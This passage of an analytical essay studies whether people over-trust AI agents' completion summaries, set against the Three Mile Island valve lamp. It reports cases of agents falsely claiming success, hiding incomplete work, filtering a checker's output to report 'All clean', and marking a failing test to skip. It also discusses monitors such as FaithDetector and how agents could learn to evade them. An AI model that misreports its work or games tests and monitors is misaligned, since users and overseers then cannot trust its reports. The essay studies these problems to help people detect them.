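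*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which consultants used AI for a task that the researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. As is often the case, the results alone cannot show whether the consultants trusted the AI too much or judged it correctly and decided that an experimental task was not worth careful checking. Lijo suggests testing this by varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate.

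### How much a report of success changes the odds

An optimal monitor needs to know *p*, the chance that a report of success is false. As with Advani's retail agents, *p* = *f* × *s* / (1 − *f* + *f* × *s*), where *f* is the share of tasks that fail and *s* is the share of those failures that the agent reports as successes.

Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks and correctly reports its 80 successes. If it also reports 80 percent of its failures as successes, 16 of its 96 success reports are false, so a user who reads "done" should lower the estimated chance of failure only from 20 percent to 17 percent. If it reports only 10 percent of its failures as successes, 2 of its 82 success reports are false, and the user should lower the estimate to 2.4 percent.

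The lamp at Three Mile Island had an *s* of 1 for a valve jammed open, because it went out whether the valve closed or stuck. The formula then gives *p* = *f*, so the operators learned nothing about that fault from the lamp. Their only good reason to think the valve had closed was that such valves usually close.

Some completion summaries give readers little information about whether the work is complete. In OverclaimBench, agents left 67.9 percent of reviews incomplete. Of the 988 reviews in which the agent did not admit a gap, 622 (63 percent) were incomplete, assuming that no agent admitted a gap after touching every file. A review with no admitted gap was therefore only about five percentage points less likely to be incomplete than the average review.

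Smyth and colleagues' results differ widely between models. Claude Opus 5 disclosed 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, so the chance of a gap fell from 61 percent overall to 48 percent when its report admitted none. GPT-5.6-luna disclosed 3 of 78, so the chance fell only from 78 to 77 percent, and its reports were almost as uninformative on this point as the lamp. The tasks were long and tedious, however, so *f* was probably much higher than in ordinary use.

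Long tasks also raise *f*, because an agent may take dozens of steps, while a lamp concerns a single device. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's task as a chain in which one wrong step spoils everything after it, and notes that long tasks often take around 30 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would fail 26 percent of 30-step tasks. If it reported 80 percent of those failures as successes, 22 percent of its success reports would be false.

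Suppose, using invented figures, that an undetected fault takes 60 minutes to fix and that a five-minute check finds 60 percent of faults. The check then saves *p* × 0.6 × 60 minutes on average, so under the rule for checking it is worth the five minutes when more than about 14 percent of reports are false. The table applies these figures to the two invented agents and to three of the measured rates.

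| Source of the report | Chance that it is false | Average time saved by checking | Worth five minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent that hides 10% of failures | 2.4% | 1 minute | No |
| Advani's retail agents | 12% | 4 minutes | No |
| Invented agent that hides 80% of failures | 17% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 on Lyu and colleagues' robot tasks | 27% | 10 minutes | Yes |
| OverclaimBench reviews with no admitted gap | 63% | 23 minutes | Yes |

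With these figures, someone who never spends five minutes checking the retail agents' reports shows no automation bias, even though about one report in eight is false.

### How long a check should take

In practice, people can choose how long to check. Lijo models this with a result from search theory. If a fault takes *t* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*t*), so each extra minute adds less to the chance than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *t*/*L*, and the best length for the check is then *t* × ln(*p* × *L*/*t*).

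A five-minute check that finds 60 percent of faults implies a *t* of about 5.5 minutes. With a 60-minute loss, checking then starts to save time when 9 percent of reports are false. For the retail agents, the best check lasts about a minute and a half, and five minutes would be too long. The best check lasts about three minutes when 17 percent of reports are false and between ten and eleven minutes when 63 percent are. The agent with 2.4 percent false reports needs no check.

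Someone who checks optimally therefore lets faults through at the same rate however good the AI is, until the AI is good enough that they stop checking. Before that point, a better AI only saves them time. So two groups could miss the same number of faults while checking for very different lengths of time, without either being biased.

Trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a fault takes an average of five minutes to find, but ten hours to deal with if it is missed. Someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed faults are dealt with. Someone who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about seven minutes. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the search. Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, not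 on people. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures than when given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

To monitor optimally, a user must also know the error rate, and few do. For the ten-hour fault, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 0.85 percent. To be 95 percent confident that an AI is this reliable, someone would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors. A user who stops checking after a dozen good results may be right to stop, but doesn't have enough evidence to know it.

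The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who decides whether to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. As in the simpler rule, the worker weighs the effort of verifying against the chance of an error, the chance of finding it, and the gain from fixing it. In one illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker may then rationally check less than the employer wants, even without misjudging the AI.

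In the 17 percent example, if an employee loses only 20 of the 60 minutes a fault takes up, a five-minute check saves that employee two minutes on average. Skipping the check is therefore rational for the employee but a mistake for the firm. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can cause an abrupt switch from verifying to not verifying, so a sudden drop in checking doesn't prove a psychological bias either.

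### Experiments that compare kinds of signal

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with conversational assistants. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, using 11 facts such as income and credit history. They then saw the AI's verdict, which was right 70 percent of the time, and could change their answer.

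One group saw only the verdict. The other four groups could also explore the AI's reasons, each through a different format: a dashboard of charts and text, a scripted chat with buttons, a scripted chat that also discussed the participant's own reasons, or a chat in which a language model answered any question they typed. Each group had about 61 people.

| What people saw | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Average time |
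|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

A bare verdict is the closest of these to an indicator light, since it has two states and gives no reasons. People who saw it kept their right answers about five times as often as people who could talk to a language model. The dashboard alone accounts for more than half of that difference, so much of the effect seems to come from offering reasons in any form. People kept their right answers significantly less often with the language-model chat than with the dashboard, but the scripted chats were not significantly worse than the dashboard.

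Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations were more easily misled, but they also tended to accept correct advice more often. The language-model group spent the longest on the study, so haste does not explain its overreliance. Its members understood least well which facts had influenced the AI, and they did not report more trust than the dashboard group did.

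The low figure of 11 percent is uncertain. The AI was wrong about only three applicants, so each person had at most three chances to resist a wrong verdict, and results varied widely from person to person. He and colleagues also added the language-model group after registering their hypotheses.

Two of the operator experiments allow a rough comparison between silence and a written message. Skitka's students missed 41 percent of the events that their aid failed to announce but followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. In Bahner and colleagues' simulation, 22 percent of the students who had only heard a warning missed the second unannounced fault, while 74 percent of all the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis of the next fault. This suggests that a false message misleads people more than a false silence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Bahner's students had just learned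 from experience that the aid could miss a fault and had not yet seen it make a wrong diagnosis.

Other studies vary the form of the signal more directly but test something different. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* compares four cues that appear when people seem to trust an automated system too much: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, and the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." This is close to a comparison of symbols with text, but all four cues warn of trouble, whereas an unlit lamp or a "done" message suggests that there is none. A cue that interrupts people well might reassure them no more or less than the others.

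*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how human an AI sounds. Eighty-one people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then heard an AI recommend one. The AI used the same words in either a voice with breaths and hesitations or a flat, mechanical one. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. The voice made no detectable difference, although participants clearly heard the two as different. The study did not score any diagnosis as correct, so it shows that the AI influenced people but not that they relied on it too much. Yazan and colleagues did find that a warm style had an effect, but they changed the chatbot's words, which suggests that wording matters more than the sound of the voice.

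*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a language-model assistant with a dashboard in industrial tasks. The researchers did not predict which one people would rely on more. Their earlier work suggested that a conversation takes less effort than a dashboard but can make the evidence behind an answer harder to inspect.

Nobody seems to have compared an indicator light with a completion summary for the same finished work, so the evidence for either answer is indirect. A simple experiment could give all participants the same results from the same agent, with the same share of false reports and the trace one click away. Half would see a green light and half a written summary, and the researchers would record who opened the trace and who found the faults.

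### The case for stronger bias

In a summary, an agent can offer an innocent explanation for a warning sign before the reader sees it. When Zewe learned that the pipe at Three Mile Island was hot, he had to come up with his own explanation, a leak and leftover heat. In the discount-code example, the agent might have added, "One test is skipped because it depends on the server's clock." If the owner later saw the skipped test in the trace, it would look like something the agent had already dealt with. Skitka's scenario experiments, in which people seldom favoured the computer over better evidence, did not include explanations of this kind.

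Unlike lamps, summaries also give reasons. Reasons made people more willing to accept wrong verdicts in He and colleagues' experiment, and Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong answers. This is probably the best-supported argument that summaries produce stronger bias. But both experiments concerned advice and answers, so they don't show that reasons stop people from opening a trace.

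An agent's summary and the evidence for it often have the same source, because the agent may also write the to-do list and the description of each step. At Three Mile Island, the pipe's temperature sensor worked independently of the lamp, so it could have exposed the lamp's error. In a preliminary study of eight people by Zhou and colleagues, the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it took. One agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4th as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A user who compared the summary with the list would have found that they matched.

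Such a comparison has a low *d* in the checking rule. If it finds only 10 percent of faults, it saves an average of one minute in the 17 percent example, so even two minutes of rereading would take longer than it saves. It could also do harm by making the user feel that the work has passed a check. Screenshots and test output are better evidence because other software produces them, although the agent still chooses which tests to run.

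A completion summary usually confirms what the user hopes to hear. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which an AI reinforced a pathologist's mistaken estimate by matching it. Their own participants almost never reconsidered a diagnosis after the AI agreed with it. An unlit valve lamp can also confirm what an operator hopes, so agreement alone does not make summaries worse than lights. But a summary may confirm a dozen expectations at once, and a reader who accepts it may not check any of them.

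### The case for weaker bias

Most completion summaries deserve more trust than the lamp did as evidence about a stuck valve. A report of success from an agent with an *s* of 0.1 is very informative, whereas the lamp gave no information about whether the valve was stuck. If people checked equally little after each, the lamp would have produced the greater bias. This argument fails for an agent like GPT-5.6-luna on OverclaimBench.

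Regular users of agents also see them fail. An operator could work for years without seeing a stuck relief valve, but many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents often claimed to have finished when they had not. Seeing an aid fail once made the students in Manzey and colleagues' study much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. If agents' failures have a similar effect, regular users should be more careful than the operators were.

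The protection works only if users notice the failures, and Bahner and colleagues found that it covered only the kind of failure people had experienced. A developer who has often seen agents break a program may learn to run the program, but not to look for files the agent never opened. Failures should also become rarer as agents improve, which would partly justify less checking but give users less practice in spotting the failures that remain.

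Users can question an agent, but not a lamp. Sometimes this works. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues collected, agents admitted that their claims were wrong or unsupported. But the answers come from the system whose work is in doubt. In He and colleagues' study, the people who could ask a language model anything were the least likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Asking "Did you run the test for yesterday's code, and what was the result?" is useful if the agent responds with the test's output, but much less useful if it only reassures the user again.

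A summary also contains specific claims, each of which gives the reader something to test. An owner who reads "Checkout now rejects expired discount codes" can try one on the checkout page, while an unlit lamp gives no hint of what else to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) offers some evidence that being specific helps. When an AI's answer showed uncertainty about particular relations it had stated, people clicked links for 20.4 percent of wrong answers and 11.8 percent of right ones, and their web searches followed the same pattern. There was no significant difference of this kind when answers had no uncertainty markings or had them on individual words.

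However, that result concerns specific doubts, whereas completion summaries mostly make specific claims of success. Such claims also do not help the reader think of what the agent left out.

The arguments for weaker bias mostly depend on users testing the claims in a summary. A list of claims to test gives them a better starting point than an indicator light does. The experiments suggest that bias is stronger when users only read the summary and its reasons reassure them without any testing, though none of the experiments involved a report of finished work.

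### Training, time pressure and stakes

Many people who use agents have no training in supervising them, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. These users may check too little because they don't know how to check well, whereas an operator may check too little after learning to rely on a particular instrument.

The crew also had to make decisions within minutes while alarms went off. The shop owner can open the trace tomorrow, but nothing forces them to open it at all. Time pressure has mixed effects on how people use AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. In the research on pathologists, however, AI estimates that matched a pathologist's mistake reinforced it less under time pressure.

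Many users say they check more when the stakes are higher. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified what a language model told them, 51 percent said it depended on the situation, and 11 percent said they never did. One participant checked when the information "really has to be correct", for example in a university essay. These are self-reports, but the policy they describe is sensible.

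Raw rates of checking cannot settle the comparison, because the amount of checking that is reasonable depends heavily on the stakes. With a five-minute check and a one-hour loss, the shop owner can reasonably skip the check when a report has a 10 percent chance of being false. Suppose instead that a check takes one minute and finds 60 percent of faults, and that a fault wastes a million minutes of work, which is far less than the damage at Three Mile Island. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is greater than one in 600,000. A control-room crew could check a hundred times as often as the shop owner and still fall further short of the amount of checking its stakes justified.

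## What makes people check, and what makes a report worth believing?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required control rooms to show the actual position of relief and safety valves. A better signal like this makes a report more accurate. Other measures make a report easier to check or get people to check it more often. A measure that does one of these things may not do the others.

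### What the new valve indicators measured

The requirement is item II.D.3 of NUREG-0737, the NRC's November 1980 list of changes after the accident. It covered every plant with an operating licence and every applicant for one, according to the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. A plant could measure either the valve's position directly or the flow in the pipe beyond it. If the equipment did not meet the standard for safety systems, the plant also needed a backup.

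*Accident Monitoring Instrumentation* (1995), a licence filing to the NRC for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, describes both methods. A switch on each relief valve's stem, the rod that moves the part blocking the flow, shows whether the stem is in its open or shut position. One of the plant's two reactors had these switches before the Three Mile Island accident, so an alternative to Three Mile Island's command indication already existed. After the accident, the plant also fitted that reactor's valves with acoustic detectors, which pick up the noise of escaping steam.

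*Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (Hartman, 1980) describes tests of acoustic detectors on six types of valve. Open valves were between 100 and 1,000 times louder than shut ones. In one plant test, the detectors immediately showed that a relief valve had not shut completely and was leaking.

A stem switch measures only the stem, so it can give a false reading if the stem separates from the part that blocks the flow. In 2017, the stem separated in an emergency cooling valve at the LaSalle plant in Illinois, although workers had tested the valve in 2015 and found nothing wrong, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant*. Workers for one plant owner took apart 26 valves of a suspect design and found problems in 24.

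Bad settings and wiring can also make indicators wrong. After workers changed the switch settings on some valves at San Onofre in California, the control room showed the valves as closed when they were partly open. An NRC information notice describes a flaw in control circuits that could produce a wrong position reading during a loss-of-coolant accident.

An acoustic detector avoids some of these errors because it responds to the steam itself. But silence may mean the valve is shut, another valve has stopped the flow, or the detector has failed. Beaver Valley's licence required a monthly check of each detector.

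Wrong position readings seem to have been uncommon. NRC guidance based on a 1985 staff review describes them as too infrequent to justify relying only on indicators at the valve itself. Extra sensors had a drawback at Beaver Valley, where the licence required so many working indicators that the failure of a spare could force a shutdown. In 1995 the plant asked the NRC to require only one type of indicator per valve.

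### Taking a fresh reading of an agent's work

In the discount-code example, the trace records "File saved" after the agent rewrote the date check. This message comes from the editing tool and describes only the moment of saving. A true state indication could come from a separate program that opens the file after the agent has finished and shows the owner the file's location, the time it was read, and the current code for the date check. The agent must not be able to alter this program, and the reading should go directly to the owner instead of through the agent's summary.

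Such a reading would show if the agent had saved the file in the wrong folder or undone the change in a later step. It takes a fraction of a second and makes the report more accurate even if the owner does no extra checking. But it would not show that a correct edit had no effect. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent had made the edit, but the search page still requested 100 results each time.

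Rereading the file is like putting a switch on the valve stem. Trying an expired code on the live checkout page is more like listening for steam, because it tests the result the owner wants. A program could also try the code, but someone would have to write that check for this task, whereas a program that rereads files works for any task that changes them.

Real output can still mislead if the agent chooses which part to show. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection filtered the output of a code checker, leaving a line that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean." The line was evidence only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

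### Tests written by the same agent

An agent has often written the tests it reports as passing, so they aren't independent evidence that its work is correct. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) points out that developers rarely write tests before they give an AI a task, so the AI writes them along with the code. If it has misunderstood the request, the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. For example, if the shop's agent wrongly assumes that a code stays valid for one day after its expiry date, it will write a date check that accepts a code that expired yesterday and a test that expects that code to work. The test will pass, so the report "all tests pass" will be true even though the date check is wrong.

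Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstandings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the code is wrong in 20 percent of tasks, correct code always passes, and tests written by someone else catch 80 percent of faults. If the code passes those tests, the chance that it is wrong falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the agent writes the tests instead, and three-quarters of the faults come from misunderstandings that the tests share, the tests catch only 80 percent of the remaining quarter, or 20 percent of all faults. A pass then lowers the chance that the code is wrong only to about 17 percent.

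The agent may also be able to change the tests, as the shop's agent did when it marked the failing one to skip. The owner could get better evidence by writing down one expired code and one valid code before the agent starts, with the right result for each, and keeping the list where the agent cannot edit it. This takes a few minutes, and the owner can reuse the list after every later change. Wang and colleagues support tests that record a requirement once like this, but they think many small requests do not justify the work.

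### Attaching live evidence to an answer

When an agent's task is to find something on the web, the fresh reading can be the web page itself. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system in which a language model reads the agent's trace and selects the pages and details that the answer depends on. The system then opens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the important details in red.

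One agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a neighbouring city. A user of HANSEL could see the wrong location on the page, correct it there and keep the agent's other filters.

HANSEL saves reading because most of a trace isn't needed to check the answer. In 96 traces that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, agents averaged about 12 steps and 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL found 86 percent of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence.

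Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat display with links to the agent's sources for the other four. They could open the full trace in both cases. They had five minutes per task to submit the right answer, either by accepting the agent's answer or by correcting it.

| Result | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
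|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time for right answers | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Effort on right answers (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |

HANSEL clearly made checking easier. It may also have made people more accurate, but when the agent was wrong, the difference was only two answers out of 28, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, which resembles the effect of the green check marks in the Microsoft study. The confidence figures combine right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether people became more confident in their mistakes.

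Part of the saving probably came from people doing less independent work. With the ordinary display, they reached only two of their 42 right answers without opening an outside browser, and some ignored the agent's answer and redid the task themselves. With HANSEL, they reached 23 of 46 right answers without leaving the system. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected. The pages are live, so they do not depend on the agent's account, but a model chooses which ones people see by reading the agent's trace.

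HANSEL can also expose some omissions. One agent was asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own knowledge without consulting a page. HANSEL would show no evidence for that answer, whereas a fluent summary could hide the fact that the agent hadn't checked.

The study could not show whether HANSEL would make people check more often, because Zhang and colleagues had asked participants to submit correct answers and a researcher was present throughout.

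### Committing to a view first

Making checks easier helps only people who start one. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them: making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, slowing the decision down, and letting people choose whether and when to see the recommendation. According to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, the forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

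Ashktorab and colleagues then tried the idea on written text. Thirty-four employees of a large company answered questions about topics such as parental leave and travel rules, using a reference document and an AI's draft answer. Four of the eight drafts contained false information. In half of their tasks, participants also had a forcing function. One group had to write their own answer before seeing the draft, another had to read the document first, and a third saw which sentences in the document most resembled the draft.

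The forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false drafts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Committing to an answer first also seems to have had limited effect in He and colleagues' loan experiment. Everyone in it did so, but people who could explore the AI's reasons still gave up most of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

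Someone who has handed a whole task to an agent usually has no answer of their own to commit to, but they could commit to a check before opening the summary. The shop owner, for example, might write "yesterday's code must fail" and then try that code. This would steer the owner away from generic checks, such as seeing whether the page loads, but it would take time after every report, including the true ones, and none of these experiments tested this approach. The evidence is better for letting people experience a failure, which made the students in Manzey and colleagues' simulator less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later.

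### Summaries that separate evidence from inference

Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims success, it should state which version of the work it means, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim, and what nobody has checked yet. One agent in their collection tested a plugin (an add-on to another program) with a stand-in for the program it would connect to. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Under this proposal, the agent would report the result of the stand-alone test and add that startup in the real program remained to be checked.

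A report like this would be more accurate, and easier to check because it tells the reader what to try next. Yang and colleagues say its effect on readers' decisions has not yet been tested. The closest test of an itemised report is the Microsoft study's list of requirements, which had little effect on accuracy. The experiments on hedged wording used answers to questions, so their results may not apply to reports of finished work.

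Training agents to avoid false claims could also make them say too little. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding explanatory pop-ups in seven places but had missed one, a button on a chart. An honest correction would still list the places it had updated and say that it had missed the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the falsehood but also useful information. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring a report separately from the work it describes, and marking it down for being too cautious as well as for overstating.

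### Automated checking of claims against the trace

A program can compare a complete report with the trace, the record of the work that came before it, before a person reads either. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, with the model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims that the trace could support or contradict. It then looks for relevant evidence, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason for each label.

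The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had labelled by hand, taken from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked it, in a single request, to find any unfaithful claims. The main score, macro-F1, combines how many of the unfaithful claims the program finds with how many of its alarms are right. It does the same for faithful claims and averages the two results.

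| Measure | FaithDetector | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them, or roughly one for every six or seven reports. About one in 30 of the claims it accepted was unfaithful, compared with one in five of all claims. It also wrongly flagged about 40 faithful claims.

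In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the user had to press a "Load more" button, which the single request missed. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was about an agent's claim that an installation had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before, the installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The flag was reasonable by the standard that the NRC applied to valves, since the agent had inferred the file's state from a successful command.

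FaithDetector could make checking much easier by pointing readers to the doubtful claim and the evidence against it, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on readers, who might take the absence of an alarm as proof that a report is true. It also works only from the trace, so it could flag "Checkout now rejects expired discount codes" as unsupported but could not try a code to find out. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may share some errors with the detector.

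### AI judges and simple classifiers

The five AI judges in Advani's study did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score on the customer-service conversations, 0.64 (where 0.5 is chance), when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and 0.58 when he left it in. Four of the five judges did better without the message, so reading the agent's claim of success seems to have made most of them slightly worse at judging it.

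Advani found that three of the judges strongly favored confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated conversations that ended this way 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than ones in which the agent admitted failure. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, the best score was 0.54, and the judges tended to treat a longer list as a sign of success.

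FaithDetector may have done better partly because GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks also differed, since FaithDetector compares individual claims with evidence, whereas the judges gave one verdict on a whole task. GPT-6 Astra still missed 40 percent of the unfaithful claims when it had only the single request, so a newer model alone does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues did not test which part of their procedure made the difference.

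Advani also trained simple classifiers to learn from labelled examples which words or actions tend to accompany false success. On tasks they had not been trained on, they scored about 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld. A classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge. When the customer-service classifier flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, although half of its flags were false alarms. Someone who reviewed a random tenth would catch only 10 percent.

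Advani contrasts this 72 percent with 13 percent for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 45 percent of the judge's conversations were false successes, compared with about 7 percent of the classifier's, so flagging a tenth of the judge's conversations could have caught at most about 22 percent of its false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a better guide to the difference, which is still large.

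The classifiers learn patterns and do not check facts, so a flag does not tell the reader what is wrong. They also work less well in unfamiliar settings. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69, though adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised this to about 0.8. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in the style of confident success, which changed both classifiers' and judges' verdicts in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues warn that if developers train agents using an imperfect detector such as FaithDetector, the agents may learn to evade it.
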